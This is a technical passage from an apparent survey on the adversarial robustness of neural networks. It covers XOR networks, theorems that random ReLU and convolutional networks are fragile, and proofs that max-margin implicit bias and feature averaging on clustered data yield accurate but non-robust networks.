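The second assumption has support for very wide networks but can fail for small ones. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) shows that training very wide networks on the logistic loss finds the classifier with the largest margin among functions of a given size, measured by a norm related to T. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives an example of a small network where the assumption fails. Its two hidden neurons start in opposite directions and keep those directions throughout training, although a different arrangement would achieve the required margins with smaller weights.

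*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that a preference for large margins leads to fragile networks on some other data.

### Two neurons with biases

Even for XOR, having the smallest weights no longer guarantees that a network is the most robust if it can add a constant (a bias) to its score and this constant does not count towards the size of the weights. The two-neuron solution given earlier, |x₁ + x₂| − 1, then achieves the same margins and also has T = 2√2. Its decision boundary is a pair of parallel lines, and every corner is 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the nearest line.

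In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks of this kind on XOR. They drew every starting weight and bias uniformly between −1/√2 and 1/√2 and trained on all four inputs at every step, so the runs differed only in their starting values. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. After ten million steps, 296 networks had a loss below 10⁻¹², which is possible only if all four answers are right.

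A clustering algorithm sorted these 296 networks into six types, and Theiss and colleagues give a formula for a representative of each. All six formulas have the same kind of boundary, two parallel lines 0.71 from the corners. This is the largest distance possible with parallel lines, because each line has to pass between a corner and the diagonal joining the two corners of the other class, and the corner is √2 from that diagonal.

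If these formulas describe the trained networks well, about 30% of runs produce an accurate network with a radius of at least 0.5, and close to 0% produce one with a radius of at least 0.8. The same 1,000 runs can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about P(robust given accurate), depending on the required radius.

The radius of 0.71 is calculated from the formulas, and individual networks deviate from them. The hidden layer seems to vary little. Each hidden neuron switches on along a line, and of the 592 lines, 19 were at an unusual distance from the centre and 2 had an unusual angle. But the decision boundary also depends on the output weights and bias, so it matches the formulas exactly only if the scores at the four corners are equal in size.

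The two largest types together contain 171 networks and correspond to |x₁ + x₂| − 1 and its counterpart 1 − |x₁ − x₂|. The other 125 networks have two hidden neurons pointing in the same direction. For the same margins, their formulas have a T one and a half times as large, so these runs did not reach the smallest weights. Their radius is still 0.71, so the extra weight did not make them less robust.

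### A survey of the minima

In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried to find nearly all the local minima of the loss, the points where training could stop. They then compared how the networks at these minima respond to changed inputs.

Their networks had one hidden layer of one to six neurons with biases. The neurons used tanh, a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1, and the inputs were coded as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. The loss explicitly favored small weights here, because it included a penalty of λ times the sum of all squared weights and biases, with λ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹.

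To find the minima, Mehta and colleagues used basin-hopping, a method from chemistry for finding stable arrangements of atoms. The search starts at one minimum, changes the weights at random, and descends to a minimum again. It then accepts or rejects the new minimum depending on how the loss has changed, and repeats. The researchers also looked for the lowest passes between minima and counted minima with the same loss as one minimum. The resulting catalogue lists each possible outcome once, so it does not show how often training from random weights reaches any of them.

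For λ = 10⁻⁶ and at least three hidden neurons, every minimum found fits all four XOR points, except the trivial one where all weights are zero. A larger penalty λ leaves fewer minima. With six hidden neurons and λ = 10⁻², only two remain besides the trivial one. One uses all six hidden neurons, and the other uses three, with the rest disconnected.

Mehta and colleagues tested stability by computing the network's output on a fine grid of inputs, with both coordinates between −0.5 and 1.5. They wanted the output to be 0 wherever the two coordinates differ by at most 0.5, and 1 everywhere else. They inspected maps of the outputs for a few representative minima. Sparser networks, those with more weights at practically zero, were more robust, though robust networks were not always sparser. The less robust networks had unwanted patches of output 1 around the diagonal y = 1 − x. All these networks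 fit the four XOR points, so training can produce accurate networks that respond quite differently from one another to inputs near those points.

This test does not measure the robustness radius, and the two can rank classifiers differently. The target region is a band whose edges are about 0.35 from the four points, or 0.71 in the coordinates used above. The most robust classifier, with c = 1, divides the square into four quadrants instead. It outputs 1 along the diagonal y = 1 − x right up to the centre, a pattern Mehta and colleagues counted as a defect. It would disagree with their target on about 19% of the grid, even though no classifier has a larger minimum radius. Their result therefore shows that sparse networks come closer to the band, but not necessarily that they have a larger radius.

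The result also does not mean that training will find the sparsest solution. In a network with more than two hidden neurons, the two-neuron solution is a saddle point, where some small changes in the weights still lower the loss. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2018) later combined a similar search for minima with Reluplex, a program that can prove robustness. It also collected distinct minima to give a qualitative picture, so it does not provide probabilities either.

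### What four points leave out

XOR has no separate test set, because fitting the four corners already solves the problem. When each corner becomes a cluster of points, fitting the training points is no longer enough. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) study such clusters with a constant fraction of the training labels flipped. They prove that after one step of gradient descent the network fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones, while its test accuracy is close to chance. Later in training, its test accuracy becomes nearly optimal. Measuring the robustness radius only at the training points would reveal little about the network after that first step.

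An adversary also has very few directions to try in only two dimensions. At c = 1, changing a corner's label takes a perturbation about 71% as long as the corner's distance from the centre. Adversarial perturbations of photographs are far smaller relative to the image and combine tiny changes to thousands of pixel values.

Adding one input dimension can change which solution training finds. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes Jarvis and colleagues' version of XOR, which adds a third coordinate equal to Δ at the corners labeled +1 and −Δ at the others. A ReLU network without biases can solve it with four neurons, each tuned to one corner, or with two neurons that use only the third coordinate. Training reaches the four-neuron solution faster when Δ is very small, and the two-neuron solution faster when Δ is large enough.

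The solution that uses only the third coordinate has a robustness radius of exactly Δ, since an adversary only has to change that coordinate by Δ. The network with c = 1 ignores the third coordinate, so its radius is still 1. When Δ is below 1, training that reaches the first solution produces an accurate network that is less robust than another one with the same architecture.

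## Random networks before any training

Training starts from random weights, so a network could be fragile before the first step. Gradient descent would then have to remove that fragility to reach a robust network. If the network starts out robust, the fragility that researchers find afterwards must come from training.

An untrained network is not accurate. On a task with two classes, it labels each image correctly with probability 1/2, because flipping the signs of all its output weights gives an equally likely network with the opposite answer. Results about random networks therefore concern the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network labels differently, whether or not the first label was right, and don't help estimate P(accurate).

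### A random linear classifier

The simplest case is a classifier that returns the sign of the score w·x. The input x has d coordinates, and we draw each of the d weights in w from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d.

1. The score is a sum of d independent terms with variances xᵢ²/d, so it follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation ‖x‖/√d.
2. The shift that changes the score fastest points along w. A shift of length r in that direction changes the score by r‖w‖, so the sign flips at a distance of |w·x|/‖w‖.
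3. For large d, ‖w‖ is close to 1. The robustness radius is therefore about |Z| × ‖x‖/√d, where Z is a draw from the standard bell curve.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels and √784 = 28, so ‖x‖/√d is 3.6% of the image's norm. A perturbation of 2.4% of the norm is enough to change the answer of half of all random linear classifiers, and 7% is enough for 95% of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so ‖x‖/√d is only 1.8% of its norm. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change these distances, because it scales the score and ‖w‖ equally.

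A shift in a random direction has much less effect. It changes the score by only about r/√d, so it must be roughly as long as the image's norm to flip the sign. An adversarial shift can therefore be about √d times shorter than a random one. In two dimensions this difference almost disappears. At the XOR corners ‖x‖/√d equals 1, which is also the largest radius any correct classifier can have there.

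### Why a random network behaves like a linear classifier

A ReLU network is exactly linear in any region where no neuron switches on or off. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, used this to extend the linear calculation to networks with one hidden layer. They show that, for an input of norm √d, the output and the length of its gradient are very likely to be of order 1. If the gradient stayed the same nearby, a shift of constant length along it would flip the output's sign. The shift would again be about 1/√d of the input's norm.

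The gradient stays nearly the same because a small shift switches few neurons on or off. A random neuron without a bias switches along a plane through the origin, so the probability that it switches between two inputs is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If an input has norm 28, a shift of length 1 turns it by at most about 2 degrees and so switches at most about 1% of the neurons on average. But an adversary who sees the weights could look for a shift that switches unusually many neurons. Bubeck and colleagues' proof for ReLU therefore has to cover all short shifts at once, which is why it puts conditions on the width.

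### Extending the result to other widths and depths

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind for the ℓ2 norm in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their adversary moves the input by gradient flow, continuously following the gradient as it changes. They prove that when each layer is much narrower than the one before, the gradient's norm stays above a constant throughout a region around x. Following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, therefore changes the output by more than its starting value.

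This holds for any fixed nonzero input, and so for most inputs from any data distribution. Earlier theorems derived fragility from the data, showing for example that every classifier is fragile on inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Daniely and Schacham's theorem also covers tasks that have a robust classifier, which are the tasks that matter for the joint probability of accuracy and robustness.

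Bubeck and colleagues then showed that the adversary needs only one gradient step. They think this supports an earlier hypothesis that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. For ReLU networks, the adversary doesn't need the gradient at x. Multiplying each hidden neuron's weight vector by its output weight and adding the results gives one direction that works across inputs.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. Its bound on the perturbation needed grows exponentially with the number of layers, but for a given depth it still shrinks as 1/√d relative to the size of the input, where d is the input dimension.

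These proofs left open whether extremely wide networks might be robust. Montanari and Wu ruled this out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022). Their proof shows that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction around x, and this weaker property needs no upper limit on the width. Their result also covers the infinite-width limit, which much of the theory of training uses.

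The table gives each theorem's conditions. In all of the theorems, the probability that a perturbation of size roughly ‖x‖/√d flips the label approaches 1 as d grows.

| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the one before | ReLU |
| Bubeck and colleagues, first theorem | One | Less than exponential in d | Smooth |
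| Bubeck and colleagues, second theorem | One | From about d log² d to about exp(d^0.24) | ReLU |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | No layer exponentially wider than another | ReLU |
| Montanari and Wu | One or more | Any, as long as it grows | Almost any continuous function |

Most of these theorems give little information about networks of a practical size. The second theorem of Bubeck and colleagues has unspecified constants, and if they were all 1, no width would satisfy its conditions for 784 inputs. Bartlett and colleagues assume, even for one hidden layer, that the narrowest layer is wider than the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest, again up to a constant. Montanari and Wu give an explicit bound on the chance that the attack fails, but it shrinks only as d^(−1/4). For 784 inputs that factor is 0.19, and it is multiplied by another unspecified constant.

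Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each combination of input dimension and width, and tried a single gradient step on 100 random inputs per network. In networks with one hidden layer, the step flipped the label every time when the dimension and width were both above 50. The step also reached a 100% success rate on networks with up to six hidden layers, but the deeper networks had to be larger.

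### Random networks that are robust but useless

Some random networks are robust. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs d is large and the network has at least d³ hidden layers, all wide enough, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is almost the same for all inputs of a given norm. Such a network gives every input the same label, so no perturbation can change the label. For 784 inputs, d³ is about 482 million layers.

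Montanari and Wu give an example that needs no extra depth. If each neuron computes max(0, z − 1) and the inputs are very small, every neuron outputs zero, so the network does too. A small perturbation leaves the output at zero.

Both networks give the same output for every input, so they are perfectly stable but cannot be accurate. A robustness radius measured without accuracy can therefore be misleading, and a high probability of robustness before training would not imply a high probability of being both accurate and robust.

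### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of an image, so its first layer contains far fewer independent random numbers than a fully connected layer of the same size. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that such networks are fragile too. Each position of the input holds a list of numbers called channels, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel. The proof is simplest for odd activations, such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output:

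1. Apply the same rotation to the channels at every position. The first layer's random weights favour no direction, so rotating the input is equivalent to drawing another, equally likely network.
2. The network is odd, so half of all the rotated versions of x have each label.
3. In high dimension, almost every rotation lies close to any given set that contains half of all rotations. The original x is therefore very likely to be close to a rotated version with the other label.

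Only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as they do not depend on the first layer. Daniely proves a similar theorem for fixed-depth ReLU networks in which every layer is random and the number of channels grows faster than the logarithm of the input's size. Neither proof gives a method for finding the perturbation.

The guaranteed distance shrinks as the number of channels grows, and more pixels do not make up for having few channels. For odd activations, the distance is at most τ/√(c − 2) times the input's norm, where c is the number of channels. The probability that this guarantee fails is at most 2e^(−τ²/32), a bound that is below 1 only if τ exceeds 4.7. A colour photograph has three channels, so its guaranteed distance is more than 4.7 times the image's norm. The theorem is therefore informative only for inputs with many channels.

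### The same distance as a robustness guarantee

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same ‖x‖/√d scaling but present it as a robustness guarantee. The theorems above are upper bounds, which show that some perturbation of about this size flips the label. De Palma and colleagues prove a lower bound, which shows that with high probability no perturbation much smaller than this flips it. Their theorem applies to infinitely wide ReLU networks with almost any combination of convolutional, fully connected and pooling layers.

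The two kinds of result are compatible, because the same distance can be small by one standard and large by another:

- **Compared with the input's norm,** the distance is small. It is 3.6% of the norm for an MNIST-sized image, and the percentage falls as the number of pixels grows.
- **As an ℓ2 length,** it does not shrink. ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value, which stays about the same when an image has more pixels.
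- **Compared with the best possible classifier,** it depends on the data. In the high-dimensional XOR problem, ‖x‖/√d is 1, and no accurate classifier can have a radius above 1 either, because some inputs with different labels are only 2 apart. A random network is then about as stable as the best classifier.

On MNIST, some classifiers are much more robust than random linear ones. Pixel values are at most 1, so the median ℓ∞ radius of a random linear classifier is at most about 0.03. One of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified has a robust accuracy above 95% at ℓ∞ distance 0.1.

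The proven lower bound is also much weaker than the scaling suggests. For 784 pixels and a network that keeps the image at full resolution, the formula guarantees that at least half of all random networks have an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.017% of the image's norm. The median for a random linear classifier was 2.4%, about 140 times as large. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge their constant is not sharp. For each input dimension, they also attacked 200 random networks at 10 inputs each, and the median distances followed the predicted scaling from about 100 dimensions up.

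Their theorem also covers shifts in a direction chosen without looking at the weights. For the same kind of network, at least half of all random draws keep their label until the shift reaches 31% of the image's norm. This agrees with the linear case, where random noise is far less effective than an adversary.

De Palma and colleagues show that the distance from an input to the classification boundary, divided by the size of the input in the same norm, scales as 1/√d in every ℓp norm, where d is the input dimension. The customary perturbation limits for CIFAR-10 do not follow this pattern. If pixel values are allowed to go outside the range 0 to 1, a random linear classifier given an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 keeps its answer under every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5 with probability 32%, but under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255 with probability only 0.6%.

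### Comparing random and trained networks

De Palma and colleagues also trained networks and measured the distances again. They used small residual networks, a convolutional design in which some connections skip layers, and trained them to separate odd from even digits in MNIST and one group of five classes from the other five in CIFAR-10. They pooled the ℓ1 distances from 250 trained networks, each attacked at 20 images.

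| Task | Average training accuracy | Average test accuracy | Effect of training on the median distance at training and test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 99.8% | 99.4% | No significant change |
| CIFAR-10, two groups of classes | 98.8% | 82.5% | Falls to roughly a third |

On MNIST, accurate networks were therefore about as fragile at real images as random networks were. Training did reduce the distance at images made of random pixels. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the distance at both real and random images, but the order of magnitude stayed the same.

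De Palma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the datasets. MNIST digits all have the same background and roughly fill the image, which may make it easier for a network to place them far from the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with training accuracy 16.3 points higher than test accuracy. They may rely on noise-like patterns that an adversary can easily change.

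These measurements come closer to P(robust given accurate) than any of the theorems, at least for MNIST. But a median over all networks and images does not show how many networks were robust. If 5 of the 250 networks had been exceptionally robust, the median would hardly have moved. The distances also come from attacks, so the true distances may be shorter.

Daniely and Schacham ran a smaller experiment on the same odd-or-even task. They trained networks with 2 to 8 layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer, and rescaled every image to norm 28, so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. They then attacked 1,000 images with gradient descent and changed the label of most of them within a few units (3 units would be about 11% of the norm). These trained networks may be somewhat more stable than a random linear classifier, but the distances needed to change their labels are still of a similar order.

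### Trained networks are not random

All these proofs require random, independent weights. Training makes each weight depend on the data and on the other weights, so the proofs no longer apply. Daniely's theorem for odd activations allows arbitrary later layers, but it also fails to apply because training adjusts those layers to fit the first one.

One result from De Palma and colleagues takes training data into account. It concerns a form of Bayesian inference in which we repeatedly draw random networks and keep only those that fit the training labels. If the labels came from another random network of the same kind, the networks we keep have, averaged over the possible labels, exactly the same distribution of distances as untrained ones. But real labels do not come from a random network, and gradient descent does not choose among the fitting networks in this way. De Palma and colleagues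 note evidence that gradient descent produces less robust networks than Bayesian inference, and they only conjecture that their guarantee extends to ordinary training.

Bartlett and colleagues also leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. In the lazy regime, training hardly changes the weights, so some of the random network's fragility could survive. But the starting point need not matter. On XOR, with fixed output weights and small enough steps, practically every correct network ends up close to the most robust one possible.

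Fragility before training therefore does not determine the probability that an accurate network is robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, by Vardi and colleagues, avoids this problem by analysing the networks that gradient flow reaches.

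## Clustered data: networks that are almost surely accurate and almost surely fragile

In clustered data, the inputs form k groups around widely separated centres, and all inputs in a group have the same label. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify such inputs both accurately and robustly, so training can be blamed if the network it produces is fragile. Several theorems show that standard training on this kind of data does produce a fragile network, whatever the random seed. The proofs rely on the implicit bias of gradient descent.

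### Which weights the logistic loss favours

Let y be the label of an example x, either +1 or −1, and let N(x) be the network's score. The signed score q = yN(x) is positive when the network gives the right label. The logistic loss of the example is log(1 + e^(−q)), which never reaches zero, so gradient flow keeps enlarging the weights forever once the network fits the training data. Only the direction of the weight vector θ can settle. The direction is all that matters here, because doubling every weight and bias multiplies the score by four and changes no label. (The networks in this section have no bias on the output.)

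Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved a theorem about this direction, which *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* takes as its starting point. If the loss at some time is low enough to guarantee that every training example has the right label, the direction of θ converges to that of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the following problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² while keeping yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

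The lowest signed score on the training set is the margin. Shrinking the weights at a fixed margin is equivalent to raising the margin at a fixed size of the weights, so this is a max-margin problem. A KKT point is a θ that satisfies three conditions for some numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, one for each training example:

1. Every signed score yᵢN(xᵢ) is at least 1.
2. θ equals the sum over i of λᵢ∇[yᵢN(xᵢ)], where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights.
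3. λᵢ is zero for every example whose signed score is above 1.

A rough calculation shows why gradient flow leads to such a point. When an example's signed score q is large, its logistic loss is close to e^(−q), so it pushes the weights along the gradient of q with a strength of about e^(−q). If one example's signed score is 5 lower than another's, it pushes about 150 times as hard. Late in training, nearly all the push comes from the examples with the lowest signed scores, so if the direction of θ settles, it has to be the direction of their combined push.

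For a hidden neuron j with input weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and output weight vⱼ, the second condition becomes

wⱼ = vⱼ × the sum over i of λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ, and bⱼ = vⱼ × the sum over i of λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if example i activates the neuron and 0 if it does not. (Exactly at the switching point, it can be anything in between.) The neuron's weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. Inputs whose label matches the sign of vⱼ enter with a plus sign, and the others with a minus sign.

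The fragility theorems hold for every KKT point, even one that is neither the solution with the smallest weights nor a local minimum.

### A large margin can mean a short distance

For a linear classifier with score w·x, a larger margin means a larger robustness radius. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, so if every signed score is at least 1, the smallest ‖w‖ gives the largest minimum distance. For XOR without biases, too, the network with the smallest weights was the most robust one possible.

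Vardi and colleagues give a simple example where they conflict. It has d training inputs in d dimensions, where xᵢ is √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere, and half of the inputs have each label. The table compares two networks for d = 10,000, both of which give every training input a signed score of exactly 1. Each network has one neuron per training input, and neuron j has output weight yⱼ.

| | With biases | Without biases |
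|---|---|---|
| Input weights of neuron j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights per neuron | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| Shortest perturbation that changes a label | at least 50 | 1.41 |

The sums of squares use the rescaling of each neuron that makes the sum smallest, as in the XOR calculation. By this measure, the network without biases has weights about a hundred times smaller, so it does much better on the max-margin objective, but it is also far more fragile.

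With biases of −1, each neuron responds only to inputs fairly close to its own training input, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 = 50 activates another neuron. Without biases, every training input lies exactly at the threshold where all the other neurons switch on. An adversary can add 0.02 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the other class, a perturbation of length √5000 × 0.02 ≈ 1.41. The neuron for each of those coordinates then outputs only 0.0002, but together these neurons output 1, which cancels the correct score.

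### Nearly orthogonal training inputs

The general theorem by Vardi and colleagues covers m training inputs of norm √d, with each label on at least a fixed share of them. Let p be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different inputs. The theorem requires

m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)),

so the inputs have to be nearly at right angles to one another.

A robust network exists for such data. It has one neuron per training input, with a negative bias as in the example. If no inner product exceeds d/2, changing the network's label for any training input takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

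Gradient flow does not find this network. Vardi and colleagues prove that at every KKT point, a single vector z defeats the network on the whole training set. Subtracting z from any positive example makes its score negative, and adding z to any negative example makes its score positive. The vector is a multiple of the sum of all yᵢxᵢ, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/m). The proof has four steps:

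1. Every training example has a signed score of exactly 1.
2. A neuron with a positive output weight is a sum of training inputs, with plus signs for positive examples and minus signs for negative ones. Its inner product with z is positive, because each training input has an inner product of d with itself, and this outweighs the products with all the others, which add up to less than about d/3. Subtracting z therefore never raises the neuron's input.
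3. For a neuron with a negative output weight the signs are reversed, so subtracting z raises its input. Some of these neurons may be off at a positive example, but their inputs are only slightly below zero. A short first part of the shift brings all of them to the point where they switch on.
4. The rest of the shift lowers the score by at least 2, from 1 to −1. The negative neurons are strong enough for this because together they have to give every negative example a signed score of 1.

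Random initialisation can affect which training inputs each neuron combines. The direction of z works against all such combinations, so the theorem needs no assumption about the starting weights or the width. That direction depends only on the training data, so the same z also works against a network retrained with a new seed. If "accurate" means fitting every training example and the required robustness radius exceeds the length of z, P(robust given accurate) is exactly zero in the limit of long training. The theorem does not cover how often training fits the examples.

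The bound on m is very restrictive for random data. In 10,000 dimensions, two random inputs of norm 100 typically have an inner product of about 100 in absolute value, and the largest among a dozen inputs is around 250. The bound then allows only about a dozen training examples, compared with about 3,300 if the inputs are exactly orthogonal.

Vardi and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold for much larger training sets, and tested this on random inputs with random labels. They trained networks of width 1,000 in up to 1,000 dimensions on as many as d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 for d = 1,000), with five seeds for each setting. They trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, to get close to a KKT point. At least 92% of the examples had signed scores within 10% of the lowest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's labels for all of these. Varying the width from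 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

Five failures in five runs would, on their own, be compatible with a success probability of up to 45%. It is more informative that the perturbation needed varied little between seeds.

### Clusters and new inputs

Knowing that a network is fragile at its training inputs does not establish how it behaves on new ones. With random labels, the network also has nothing to learn beyond the training set. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems by replacing the single inputs with clusters.

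Each input is x = μⱼ + ξ, where μⱼ is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster and ξ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. Each centre has norm √d and a fixed label. Only the centres, rather than all the training inputs, have to be nearly orthogonal, so the training set can now be much larger than d.

When σ = 1, the noise has a length of about √d, the same as the centre. The clusters still hardly overlap because the noise is spread over all d dimensions. Along the line joining two centres, its standard deviation is only 1, while orthogonal centres are √(2d) apart, or about 141 for d = 10,000.

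Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the training set, the network at every KKT point classifies new inputs accurately, but an adversary can change its answers on new inputs with a perturbation much shorter than √d. As before, the result holds for any width, and perturbations along a single direction work against all of these networks. A robust network of the same type exists, and it withstands perturbations of a length proportional to √d.

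The number of training examples must be at least proportional to the number of clusters, k, up to logarithmic factors. This is close to the minimum possible, since a network cannot be expected to recognise a cluster absent from its training data. With 100 equally likely clusters, it takes about 519 random examples on average to get at least one from each.

The theorem goes further than fragility on the training set. Any run that reaches a training loss below 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, heads toward a network that is accurate and fragile. This is not yet a statement about the joint probability, because the theorem assumes that the run reaches this loss and describes only the limit of infinitely long training. Convergence to that limit can be very slow. The remaining error may shrink only like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for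 example from 10,000 to 100 million.

The constants matter too. For orthogonal centres, the assumptions of Frei and colleagues require

k(4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10.

With σ = 1, the condition requires about 1.4 million dimensions even for two clusters. With σ = 0.01, it allows up to 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions.

### Gradient descent from random starting weights

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) closes both gaps by following gradient descent step by step from a random start. It uses the same clusters, with σ = 1, exactly orthogonal centres and two classes of similar size. The network has m hidden neurons with output weight 1/m (positive neurons) and m with output weight −1/m (negative neurons). Each training step uses the logistic loss on the whole training set and changes only the hidden neurons' input weights and biases.

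They prove that the neurons stop distinguishing between clusters of the same class. This happens in four stages, shown here for a positive neuron with weights w:

1. **Before training,** the neuron is active on some examples from almost every cluster. Its input at an example is w·μⱼ + w·ξ. The first term is the same for the whole cluster, and the second varies from example to example with the same spread. In a cluster with N training examples, the neuron is off at all of them only if −w·μⱼ is larger than all N noise terms. These are N + 1 draws from practically the same bell curve, so the probability is 1/(N + 1).
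2. **The first step** adds some of each active positive example to w and subtracts some of each active negative one. Examples from the same cluster share a centre, so the neuron becomes active on every positive training example. Its response to the negative clusters stays close to zero.
3. **From then on,** every positive example pushes every positive neuron. If the network's scores on one cluster lag behind, the loss there is larger and its examples push harder, so the cluster catches up. Li and colleagues prove that the signed scores of all training examples stay nearly equal.
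4. **After t steps,** w is approximately λ/d times the sum of all the positive centres, with λ growing roughly like log(ηt), where η is the step size.

The negative neurons do the same with the negative centres. The network's 2m hidden neurons therefore compute almost the same function as two neurons, one for each class. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. They use it to prove, for their setting, Min and Vidal's conjecture that training converges to such a network.

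When the cluster centres are orthogonal, a single neuron can serve a whole class. No neuron could do this on XOR, because the two corners of each class are exactly opposite and so average to zero.

The biases do not prevent the averaging either. A robust network needs a clearly negative bias in each neuron, about −1 if the signed score at each centre is 1. But an active example changes the neuron's response to that example's centre about d times as much as it changes the bias. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the bias is only about 0.005 when the score reaches 1, and has the wrong sign.

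Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ over the training set and the starting weights, the network is accurate on nearly all new inputs and has almost zero robust accuracy at a radius proportional to √(d/k). P(accurate) is therefore at least 1 − γ, and the probability that the network is both accurate and robust at that radius is at most γ. As the problem grows, γ tends to zero, but they do not give a formula for it, so the theorem gives only the limits of these probabilities and not their values for any particular network.

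### The perturbation that defeats an averaging network

The averaging network is simple enough to calculate its robustness radius by hand. Suppose each class has k/2 clusters, and scale the weights so that the score at a positive centre is 1. The network is then

f(x) = max(0, A) − max(0, B),

where A is 1/d times the sum of μⱼ·x over the positive centres, and B is the same for the negative centres.

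1. At a positive centre, A = 1 and B = 0, because the centres are orthogonal and have norm √d.
2. The adversary subtracts a times every positive centre from the input and adds a times every negative centre. This lowers A by ak/2 and raises B by ak/2.
3. The score becomes 1 − ak for as long as A is not negative. It reaches zero at a = 1/k and −1 at a = 2/k.
4. The perturbation is a sum of k orthogonal vectors of length a√d, so its length is a√(kd). This equals √(d/k) when the score is zero and 2√(d/k) when it is fully reversed.

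No shorter perturbation brings the score at the centre to zero. The attack works because it makes a small change along each of the k centres, and the averaging neurons add these changes up. A neuron that responded to only one centre would be affected by only one of them.

The table puts these lengths next to others for d = 10,000 and k = 100.

| Length | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From a centre to the averaging network's boundary | √(d/k) | 10 |
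| Perturbation that fully reverses its score | 2√(d/k) | 20 |
| Radius that Li and colleagues prove for a robust network | √d/3 | 33 |
| Perturbation in their proof of fragility, equal classes | 4√(d/k) | 40 |
| From a centre to the midpoint between two centres | √(d/2) | 71 |

The main theorem gives the radius only as Ω(√(d/k)), meaning at least some unspecified constant times √(d/k). The proof uses the constant 2(1 + c), where c limits how unequal the numbers of clusters in the two classes can be. When those numbers are equal, c can be 1, which gives a radius of 4√(d/k). This is twice the distance needed to fully reverse the idealised network's output and four times the distance needed to reach its decision boundary.

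The difference matters at this size because the proof's perturbation of 40 is longer than the radius of 33 that Li and colleagues guarantee for the robust network. Their constants separate the two networks only if 4√(d/k) is less than √d/3, which requires more than 144 clusters. By the direct calculation, the averaging network's boundary is closer than the guaranteed radius when there are more than 9 clusters.

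New inputs are not exactly at a centre, but the noise changes the result very little. For the idealised network, the distance from a new input to the boundary is √(d/k) plus a draw from the standard normal distribution. With these values of d and k, nearly all inputs are between 7 and 13 from the boundary, and ordinary accuracy is practically 100%. The network counts as robust if the required radius is 5, but its robust accuracy is practically zero if the required radius is 15.

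A radius of 10 is still roughly ten times that of an untrained classifier. The inputs have a norm of about 141, so a random linear classifier has a median radius of about 0.95. The trained classifier is fragile only compared with the radius possible on these data.

By the same formula, averaging does no harm when each class has one cluster. Then k = 2, and √(d/k) is exactly half the distance between the two centres, which is the farthest the boundary can be from both. Each additional cluster brings the boundary closer to the centres, and with 100 clusters it is about a seventh as far away as with two.

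### Conditions the proofs need

The numbers in this example only illustrate the formula. The theorem by Li and colleagues requires d to be at least proportional to k¹⁰, which for 100 clusters is 10²⁰. It also requires at least about k⁷ training examples, and it only covers training for up to roughly e^√k steps. Li and colleagues chose these conditions to simplify the calculations and expect weaker ones to be enough.

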